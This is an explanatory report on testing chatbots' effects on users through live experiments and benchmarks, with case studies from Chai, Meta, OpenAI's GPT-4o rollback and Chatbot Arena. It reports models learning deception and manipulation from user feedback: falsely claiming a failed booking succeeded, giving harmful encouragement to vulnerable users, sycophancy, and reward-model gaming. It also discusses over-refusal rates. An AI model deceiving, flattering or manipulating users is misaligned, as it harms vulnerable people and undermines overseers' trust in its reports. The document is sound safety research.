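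One study, presented in 2026, followed 120 readers for five weeks. NewsREEL reached many more people, but it couldn't reliably follow the same readers for that long because it recognised them only by their browser cookies. In the 2026 study, changes to the recommender widened both the range of news people saw and the range they read. Rewriting story previews with a language model had less consistent effects.

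The POPROX team needed a decent newsletter of its own before hosting other researchers' experiments. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report that more than thirty years of news recommendation research helped them less than they had hoped.

Many of the more sophisticated published models learn a separate representation of each article, tied to its ID number. This works on a fixed set of articles but is useless for a newsletter that has to choose among new stories every morning. The team settled on a model that uses only headlines to find stories similar to those a subscriber has already clicked. They trained it on a public Microsoft dataset with different labels from those on Associated Press stories, so the model couldn't use the AP's useful labels for topics and people.

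New subscribers were another problem, since they hadn't clicked on anything yet. Commercial news apps commonly let people say whether they want to see topics such as sport, but Higley and colleagues found no research paper on news that used such stated preferences and no public dataset that contained them. They improvised by feeding the model written definitions of 14 topics as if they were headlines. They judged the results largely by reading the newsletters themselves, a method they called "taste-testing" and didn't consider satisfactory.

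Researchers had also paid little attention to how a news product is arranged. Publishers often put an editor's choice of top stories above a personalised list, but most research concerns the order of items in one list. The team found few methods for combining the editor's choices with the personalised list, and the newsletter still had a single list when they wrote. They also couldn't simply add published methods for making recommendations fairer or more diverse, because several of these reorder the same list and can undo one another's effects.

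The most important gap for safety research is the lack of evidence about effects over time. Higley and colleagues found little or no published work on how people's experience of a recommender changes over months, how long a change to the recommender takes to have an effect, or how long the effect lasts after the change ends. Clicks don't answer these questions well, because many people read the headlines and click on nothing. POPROX therefore sends a short survey every week and rotates the questions over five weeks. Very few readers filled it in during the early months, and the team was considering whether to offer rewards.

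This is one team's experience with one newsletter, and some of the problems came from using Associated Press data. Still, the team found most of them only because it had to serve real readers. Safety researchers should expect similar problems when they move a method from a benchmark into a product. A filter that blocks harmful replies when tested alone may behave differently when it runs alongside a memory feature, a character prompt and a second filter.

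### What a safety experiment would need

Inclusion Arena, NewsREEL and POPROX give researchers different kinds of access.

| Design | What a researcher can change | What a researcher can observe | What a researcher can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion Arena | The model behind some replies, or one model's prompts and settings | Which of two or three replies a user preferred | Rankings; the operators also planned to release some of the preference data |
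| NewsREEL | The program that recommends articles | Visits and clicks, with some work needed to match clicks to recommendations | Results of the contest, and tests on the two-month recording |
| POPROX | The recommender or the newsletter's presentation | Clicks and survey answers from the same people over weeks | Findings from anonymised data, under an agreement with the platform |

Inclusion Arena, NewsREEL and POPROX were designed to measure preference or relevance, not to detect whether an AI system harms the people who use it. Inclusion Arena measures which reply a user likes better, and NewsREEL measured whether readers clicked. POPROX also asks readers about their experience, but its standard questions are about news.

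Inclusion Arena already has much of what a researcher would need to test whether a warmer, more affectionate model makes Joyland's users emotionally dependent. It can send a real conversation to an outside model and return the reply. But a user may get replies from several models in one chat, so the researcher couldn't tell which model had caused a change in that user. The researcher would have to assign each user to one model at random and keep them on it for weeks, as POPROX can do with its recommenders.

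The researcher would also need to know how dependent people were at the start. The Ranking Challenge, a contest in which outside teams reorder the social media feeds of real users, offers a precedent. Its *notes from todays info session* describes an initial survey, followed by two to four weeks in which each team's program runs in the background without changing what anyone sees. This records people's normal behaviour before the experiment begins. A study of dependence could do the same and repeat the survey during and after the experiment. POPROX's experience suggests that many users would ignore the survey, and those who were struggling might be the least likely to answer. The researcher would therefore want to examine the conversations too, with personal details removed and refusals left in.

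A model that might harm people also needs closer supervision than one that might recommend a dull article. The operator could check each experimental reply before the user sees it and substitute a standard model's reply if it fails the check. Inclusion Arena already substitutes a fallback model's reply when a connection breaks, so the operator would mainly need to add a reliable check for harm. The researcher and the operator would also have to agree in advance on what would end the experiment early.

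They would also have to agree on when not to end it. Wang and colleagues say that Inclusion Arena will gradually remove unsuitable models, based partly on what users prefer. A model that encourages people to log off and call a friend might score badly and be removed before anyone could find out whether it had helped them.

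## How to measure what a model does to its users

A company that wants to know whether a warmer chatbot makes people dependent can run a randomised live experiment, in which chance decides who gets the warmer version. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and the company can use statistics to work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Setting up the experiment

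The researcher first chooses the unit of assignment, which can be a single reply, a conversation, a user or a group of users. Each unit is randomly assigned a version. A study of dependence should assign whole users. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this on Chai, an app for entertaining conversations with chatbots, by assigning groups of new users to different systems and following them for 30 days.

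Researchers call each group an arm. The control arm usually gets the current product, and its main purpose is to show what would have happened anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both arms over the semester, but it fell faster among people with the app. Without a control arm, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall.

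Comparing two versions of a model isn't always enough to measure its effect on users. Kirk and colleagues tested five strengths of relationship-seeking and found that users' attachment peaked at a moderate strength. A company that compared only its coldest and warmest versions could have underestimated the problem.

The researcher should next choose the main outcome and a duration long enough for the effect to develop, both before seeing any results. If a team checks the data ten times at even intervals and stops at the first "significant" difference, its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. A team can still stop early to protect users, but it should write the stopping rule in advance and set a stricter threshold.

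The team should also plan its analysis in advance, including which users count and what it will adjust for. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect even if no real effects exist. Fang and colleagues publicly registered their questions and hypotheses before analysing the ChatGPT trial, so readers can compare the plan with the paper.

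### Harm in the text and harm in the person

Researchers can count harmful replies from the text of the logs. They write a definition, run an automated classifier over the logs, and have people label a sample without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote each reply. The classifier needs to make mistakes about equally often for both versions. If it mistakes warmth for manipulation, it will flag a warm chatbot more often than a neutral one even if neither manipulated anyone.

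In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label what users wanted from a chatbot called Agnes AI, and checked whether its error rate differed between the two arms. Two assistants labelled 1,600 sessions without seeing the automated labels or knowing which arm each session came from. The classifier was wrong in 16.3% of sessions in one arm and 16.0% in the other. Errors at such similar rates blur the comparison but don't favour either arm.

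Logs alone can't establish whether users have become dependent, formed false beliefs or made bad decisions. Researchers can ask users about dependence in a questionnaire, and they can also watch what happens when users try to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for a time, and a browser extension recorded the first day on which anyone broke the agreement. The study used this record to track compliance, but a similar one could help measure dependence.

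To measure whether a chatbot gives users false beliefs, a researcher can ask them factual questions before the experiment, soon after it and again some weeks later. The questions should include subjects on which the chatbot tends to be wrong. Asking people how much they trust the chatbot is a poor substitute, since distrust helps them only when the chatbot's answer is false. People may also interpret a question differently the second time they are asked it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of warnings that appear during chatbot conversations, asked about trust in each of its two weeks and later used a follow-up survey partly to find out how participants had understood the repeated question.

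Researchers can measure decisions by giving users a choice with a known best answer, such as picking the cheaper of two loans after asking the chatbot for advice. They can also follow what people do afterwards. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a trial in which Reddit users who had posted toxic comments talked to a chatbot meant to change their behaviour, while a control group did not. The researchers then measured the users' activity, the toxicity of their comments, and whether moderators acted against them in the following month. None of the outcomes differed significantly from the control group's.

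### How many users an experiment needs

Researchers commonly design a trial for 5% significance and 80% power. The first figure means that if the two versions are equally harmful, there is a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. The second means that if one version really is safer by the expected amount, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each arm is:

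n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets represents the random variation in the two arms, and the denominator is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to detect.

If a safety measure halves a failure rate from 10% of cases to 5%, the bracketed terms add up to 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. If the measure instead halves a failure rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 turns (a turn is one message and its reply), n is about 470,000. For any rare failure, the number of cases needed to detect a halving is roughly 47 divided by the original rate.

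This assumes that every turn is independent, but turns from the same user aren't. A person in crisis may receive several bad replies, while most people receive none. To allow for this, the researcher multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per user and ρ is the correlation between turns from the same user. With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the trial needs about 917,000 turns per arm, or 46,000 users. For a failure this rare, a correlation of 0.05 means that if a user gets one bad reply, each of their other turns has about a 5% chance of getting one, roughly 500 times the usual rate.

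False alarms can make a difference between arms far harder to detect. A classifier that catches every harmful reply but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about 110 replies per 100,000 in one arm and 105 in the other. The researcher would need nearly 7 million turns per arm to tell those rates apart, even if the turns were independent. Having people read the flagged replies would solve this problem, and there would be only about 500 to read in 470,000 turns.

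When a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean conversations therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations.

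Two published estimates for chatbots fall between the rates in the two worked examples. The Decoder reports a rate of 1 in 2,500 for reliance and dependency in Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The table applies the formula and the rule of three to all four rates, assuming the cases are independent.

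| Original failure rate | Cases per arm to detect a halving | Clean cases needed to show the rate is lower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of cases | 430 | 30 |
| 0.15% of users in a week | 31,000 users | 2,000 users |
| 1 in 2,500 conversations | 118,000 conversations | 7,500 conversations |
| 10 in 100,000 turns | 470,000 turns | 30,000 turns |

Studies that measure questionnaire scores need far fewer people, because every participant contributes a number instead of a rare yes or no. To compare average scores, each arm needs n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² people, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the difference to detect. On Fang and colleagues' five-point dependence scale, the standard deviation was 0.73 after the first week. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 840 people per arm, or fewer if the researchers adjust for each person's starting score.

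### What breaks the comparison

Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but they can become hard to compare later.

If users in one arm affect users in the other, the experiment can miss the harm. This problem, which statisticians call interference, would have arisen in Encultured AI's shared game world. It can also arise with private chatbots, for example when a teacher passes on a chatbot's false claim to a class, or when a company trains both versions on conversations from both arms. The remedy is to assign whole groups to each arm, choosing groups that have little contact with one another, such as households, schools or game servers.

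Assigning users by group provides less information than assigning them individually because members of a group resemble each other. The multiplier for repeated turns applies here too. With 40 servers of 500 players and a correlation of 0.01 within each server, the multiplier is about 6, so 20,000 players provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones would. Adding servers helps more than adding players to existing ones.

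Novelty can exaggerate an effect or reverse it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 0.17 points less engaging with each session, and the distant models 0.19 points more engaging. Researchers should report results week by week and continue the trial until the gap between the arms stabilizes. Existing users may also dislike any change from the version they know. Testing on new users avoids this problem, but the results may not apply to people who have used the product for years.

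Dropout undoes the randomisation if people leave for reasons connected with the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. The study wasn't randomised, but it shows how many participants a long trial could lose. If 10% of the people who came back were dependent, the share in the original group could be anywhere from 4% to 67%, depending on what happened to the others. The researchers used a statistical correction that estimates who tends to return, but its reliability depends on its assumptions about why people leave.

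A better remedy is to keep collecting data from people who stop using the product. An intention-to-treat analysis then counts every user in the arm they were randomly assigned to, however little they used the product. The trial of the Flourish app did this. The method keeps the arms comparable but dilutes the measured effect. If half the users in an arm never open the product, the average effect halves, and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it.

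The product may also change during the test. If a new model or system prompt reaches both arms on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two products. If the update reaches only one arm, the researcher can't separate its effect from that of the version under test. Freezing both versions prevents both problems. Kirk and colleagues could do this because they controlled their model's weights. Researchers who depend on a company's model should record which version wrote each reply and run both arms at the same time. *Taming Toxic Talk* adjusted its analysis for the OpenAI model in use.

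Interleaving partly protects against several of these problems. The researcher gives each user answers from both versions, in random order or mixed together, and compares the two within the same person. A holiday or a user's departure then affects both versions about equally. Search companies can do this by mixing two lists of results. Lu and colleagues did something close to this with a chatbot, where one group of users received each reply from a model picked at random from three. They wanted to build a more engaging system, not to compare the three models, and they point out that each reply depended on what the other models had written earlier. Interleaving could help a researcher find which model writes more harmful replies, but not which one makes people dependent.

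### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT is useful partly because it measured outcomes in people and partly because its problems are easy to see. Participants earned $100 for completing the study. They used accounts that the researchers had set to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and received a daily email with a conversation task. They completed a short survey after each session and a weekly survey on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

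The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, but their final sample has 981, or 39%. They excluded anyone who missed three days in a row within a week, sent too few messages, returned surveys late or didn't keep to the assigned mode. These rules ensured that the remaining people had used their version, but also removed people who stopped because they disliked it or felt worse, who may have been more common in some arms than in others. By contrast, 89% of participants completed Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

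The team also adjusted its main comparison for the time people spent with the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16, so the version people were assigned probably affected how long they used it. The adjusted comparison therefore leaves out any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking. A company deciding whether to release the engaging voice would also need the unadjusted difference.

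The results on dependence have two further weaknesses. Participants first answered the dependence questions after a week with their assigned chatbot, so any effect in that week counted as part of their starting level. The differences were also small. Dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. With about 327 people per mode, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 0.16 points by the formula for averages, although adjusting for starting scores would lower it. The differences between text and voice are best treated as provisional until checked against *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which appears to be a later version of the paper.

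The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the deactivation experiment helps fill that gap. Its researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who met their criteria, which included being willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned participants to abstain for either 14 days or one day, and the browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. They found that abstaining reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

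Having the control group abstain for one day was a good choice, because both groups had agreed to give something up. But the extension worked in Chrome, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped anyone from using a chatbot on a phone. People who would give up AI for $40 a week may also be less attached to it than those who refused. The experiment measures the effect of AI assistants in general, so a company couldn't use it to decide which of two models to release.

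### The Agnes AI experiment

Li and colleagues ran their experiment on Agnes AI, a live chatbot service based in Singapore that answers questions, gives advice and produces images, videos, slides and reports. On 12 December 2025 the platform randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two personas, which they kept for 18 days. Both personas used the same model, with about 8 billion parameters, and differed only in the system prompt.

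In one arm, 4,865 users got a chatbot with a "relational" persona, prompted to be nurturing, acknowledge the user's feelings before answering and ask how the user felt about the conversation. The other 4,721 users got a chatbot prompted to state the answer first, use few words and avoid "unnecessary emotional processing".

The relational persona increased every measure of use. The table shows the difference between the arms over the whole experiment and in each six-day period.

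| Outcome | All 18 days | Days 1–6 | Days 7–12 | Days 13–18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | +8.1% | +3.4% | +25.4% | +30.4% |
| Time spent | +10.6% | +9.3% | +6.4% | +2.6% |
| Rounds of messages | +24.2% | +16.2% | +56.0% | +47.9% |
| Files created | +12.3% | +9.2% | +19.1% | +21.4% |

If novelty alone had caused these differences, all of them would have shrunk, and only the difference in time spent did. But users averaged 1.7 sessions in 18 days, so the later columns depend heavily on those who came back. The later differences in files aren't statistically significant, and the difference in sessions for the last six days is borderline.

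The effect also depended on what people came for. Li and colleagues sorted users by their opening message, which they wrote before the persona could influence them. In the first session, the persona made no significant difference to people who arrived with a task. Those who arrived to socialise exchanged 16% more rounds of messages but didn't create significantly more files. People looking for information exchanged about 16% more rounds and created 19% more files. After the first session, users of the relational persona started 49% more sessions with a social message and 12% more with a task.

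The main analysis overstates how precise some of these numbers are. For counts, Li and colleagues used a Poisson model, whose usual margins of error assume that the variance equals the average. Users exchanged 10.8 rounds on average, but the variance was about 1,700 because a few people talked far more than the rest. A second analysis, which doesn't need that assumption, gives an increase of 2.3 rounds per user over the other arm's average of about 9.6, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 4. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Li and colleagues report no such check for the 49% figure and don't mention an analysis plan registered in advance.

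Part of the rise in messages can also be explained simply by the fact that a chatbot that asks how the user is feeling invites another message, while one that gives a short answer doesn't. The two prompts also differed in vocabulary, sentence length and layout, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It had no arm with a more ordinary prompt either, so it can't show whether the relational persona drew people in or the terse one put them off.

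The experiment's main limitation as a safety study is its choice of outcomes. Li and colleagues measured use and output, and they note that even a finished file doesn't show that the user got what they wanted. With about 4,700 users per arm, the experiment was large enough to detect a halving of a harm that affects 1% of users, but it didn't measure any harms. A questionnaire on dependence at the start and end would have been easy to add, and would have helped show whether social sessions rose because people were becoming dependent on the chatbot or because they enjoyed talking to it.

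## What goes wrong when success means approval or engagement

Li and colleagues could measure messages and sessions on Agnes AI because the service already recorded them, and most commercial services can do the same. Clicks, ratings, conversation length and retention (the share of users still returning after a given number of days) cost almost nothing to collect and are closely tied to revenue. Paying people to judge replies, by contrast, is slow and expensive.

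Measures of approval and engagement contain information about quality, since people tend to leave a chatbot that gives bad answers. They become less reliable when a company trains or selects models to raise them, because a model can do that by flattering users, hiding its mistakes or making it hard for them to stop talking, as well as by helping them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.

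### Chai's longer conversations

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, published an early example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company added a reward model, a second program that scores possible replies, to a 6-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward model was trained on logs of users' conversations. In the simplest version, the last reply before a user stopped talking counted as a failure and every earlier reply as a success. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

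In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, adding a reward model to a chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. One 30-day test compared reward models with different targets.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
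| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a long conversation isn't a reliable sign that the user will want another one. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, although the replies were no worse.

The paper still contains placeholders for some numbers, so its finer details are best treated as provisional. Irvine and colleagues also didn't measure harm. More people came back, but the experiment can't show whether they enjoyed the app more or found it harder to give up.

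### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort at Meta, for the AI characters people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model, developing the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and releasing the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

Each round begins with conversations from the current chat model. Meta filters out private and unsafe material and takes a varied sample, and annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. Meta uses their choices to train Bradley-Terry reward models. It trains other models on users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether someone will answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta then uses these models' scores to train a new chat model, checks it offline, and compares it with the current one in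 a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. If Meta releases the new model, its conversations supply the data for the next round.

The tests measure engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among active users. Seven of the eight released versions improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth (version 14, which also gained 11.2% in depth) and up to 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals for these changes, and most of the released versions had statistically significant gains. In three smaller tests before the launch, some of the intervals included zero.

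The depth measure can rise just because light users leave, a flaw that its interval doesn't reflect. Suppose half of 100 users spend 10 minutes a week with a character and the other half spend 50, for an average of 30 minutes. If an update drives away 25 of the light users and changes nothing else, the average among those who remain rises by 22%, to about 37 minutes, although nobody is talking more. Breadth would fall, so the two measures need to be read together.

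Version 12 failed by Meta's own standards. The reward model for user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but the one for internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the model's score on one reward model, partly, it seems, by making it use far more emojis. Meta now aims to keep these win rates below 65%. This protects engagement from a faulty reward model, but a model that really is more engaging could still be bad for users.

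Nie and colleagues also found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would therefore learn to flatter. They did not optimise these predictions directly, but used them to help select training examples.

On safety, the paper mainly describes procedures. Automated classifiers block unsafe messages and replies, and every new model must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The published results mostly concern excessive caution. In users' conversations, the share of replies that refused a harmless request fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachy replies became less common in internal tests. These changes probably made the characters better to talk to. But the main results include no measure of loneliness or dependence and no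 rate of harmful replies, so readers can't tell whether the models also became less cautious when caution was needed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

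OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe. The GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

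The company had checked the model in several ways before the release.

| Check | What it showed | Why it didn't prevent the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Results were generally good | None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Ratings and usage couldn't separate flattery from help |
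| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and it gave their doubts less weight than the numbers |

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the doubts of a few experienced people. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A larger A/B test would, if anything, have made the mistake more likely, because it would have measured the same approval more precisely.

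OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old model, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and neither account includes an estimate of how many of them the update harmed.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, try some models with volunteers first, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good. This change matters most, because the company overruled a warning in April. OpenAI's first account also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but someone who has come to depend on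 a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

By August 2026, OpenAI was counting undesirable replies about self-harm and emotional reliance in its online experiments, which is a much better use of live traffic than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Harm that an average conceals

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic enough for people to notice within a weekend. Training on users' approval could also produce a model that behaves badly with only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training small models on ratings from simulated users.

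In one setting, simulated users described a problem to a therapy chatbot, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some were gullible or over-dependent and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather.

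Standard benchmarks missed most of this. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and for the therapy model that targeted 2% of users they didn't change at all. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores without removing the harmful advice.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to like bad advice. The experiments therefore show that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many there are. But this can happen even when only a small minority of users are vulnerable, and a service with millions of users seems likely to have such a minority.

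An A/B test could easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose a manipulative model raises dependence by half a point on Fang and colleagues' five-point scale, but only among 2% of users. The average across all users would rise by 0.01 points, and by the formula for comparing averages, a researcher would need about 84,000 people in each arm to detect that. Only 34 people per arm would be enough if the researcher could identify the vulnerable users before the test and include only them, assuming their scores varied about as much as other people's.

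### When companies compete for votes

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by visitors' votes, and a high rank brings a company publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 during the same three months. Testing many versions gives a company more chances of a lucky score. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

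The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit such noise by publishing only its best result. With these margins, about 21 points either way, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points too high on average.

This kind of luck fades as new votes come in after the release. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinking with more votes. Arena's case on the size of the effect is more convincing than Singh and colleagues' simulations. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and Arena points out that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed.

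But new votes can't correct for a company choosing whichever version voters like most. Arena considers this a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. Whether it does depends on what voters reward. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena first replied to the audit that it publishes scores only for released models, but Willison pointed out that this doesn't address the incentive to enter dozens of versions and keep the favourite.

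Companies also receive unequal amounts of data from the site's users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Fully open-source models received another 8.9%, which brings the total for open models close to the 40.9% that Arena gave in its reply. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions like those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

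The site had also stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. This can make scores less reliable, because the ranking depends on chains of comparisons between models. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its product.

Some of Arena's rules had changed by 2026. Its April 2026 policy requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is the one it will release. If the public version differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also explains changes to its scoring in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, and was still adding entries in October 2026. The testing rules address what happened with Llama 4, but they don't by themselves stop a company from testing many versions and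 releasing the one that voters prefer.

Even a perfectly fair leaderboard of this kind would be of limited use to a safety researcher. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive replies are to typical users asking typical questions. The audit by Singh and colleagues didn't show this, since it studied access and selection, not why people vote as they do. But visitors usually vote before finding out whether the advice worked, so they can prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident to a right one that sounds hesitant.

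### Does a market for fun protect users?

Encultured AI's founders argued that a games company's interests fit well with giving its players a good experience. The argument is strongest for faults that users notice and dislike. Meta had a commercial reason to fix characters that repeated themselves endlessly, and it reports cutting the rate of such loops by 57.8%. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within a few days.

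The argument is much weaker when people like what harms them. Users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the sycophantic model, and their ratings gave the company no reason to hold it back. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models were more engaging at first, so a company that followed the market would probably have chosen them. The market also does little to protect a small group of vulnerable users if everyone else is happy.

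None of these products was a shared game. In a shared game, an AI that wrecks other people's buildings annoys paying customers at once, so the founders would have had a strong incentive to remove it. They would have had less incentive to remove an AI companion that kept players online all night, and almost none if those players also spent the most money.

### What live feedback can catch

Live use still reveals problems nobody thought to test for. OpenAI says one of the main lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A benchmark written before that change might not have included such conversations.

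Nie and colleagues give a more mundane example. The team found in live traffic that Meta's characters often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. They collected these failures, trained the model on examples of the right behaviour, and reduced the failure rate on a difficult offline test set from 75% to 1.5%.

A service can also track harm alongside engagement. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a crude measure of harm, the daily share of words in users' conversations on Chai that appear on a list of terms for sex, violence, hate and self-harm. The share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. The measure is simple enough to cover about 2 million conversations a day, but it can't distinguish a chatbot that encourages self-harm from one that talks a user out of it. The comparison also had no control group, so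 a change in what users wanted to talk about could explain part of the fall.

A company would do better to choose a measure of harm before an A/B test and set a limit on it that no gain in engagement can override. Large services have enough traffic to measure even rare harms. Meta's characters, for example, have had millions of conversations with users. The company should also check the limit separately for the people most at risk, such as those whose earlier messages show distress, because an average over all users could hide a model that behaves badly only with them.

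## What benchmark suites measure and whether scores predict results with people

An A/B test can detect harm only after some people have used the model that causes it. Researchers can run a benchmark suite first, without exposing anyone to a dangerous reply. A suite measures how a model responds to messages that researchers chose, but people usually read the score as a forecast of what will happen when the public uses the model.

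### What benchmark suites do well

On a live service, different chatbots attract different users, who ask them different things. A benchmark sends every model the same messages, so differences between users can't explain a difference in scores.

Researchers can also set up comparisons that real users would never provide. One sycophancy test uses posts by people asking whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots 100 of these posts, each paired with a version that reverses the writer's moral position. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is probably agreeing with whoever is asking.

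Running an existing benchmark suite takes little compute. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics chips, and published the outputs and scores. Anyone with a new benchmark can run it on a few of the same models and compare the results with the published ones. Even Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for messier tests in real-world settings, say benchmarks give researchers a shared target.

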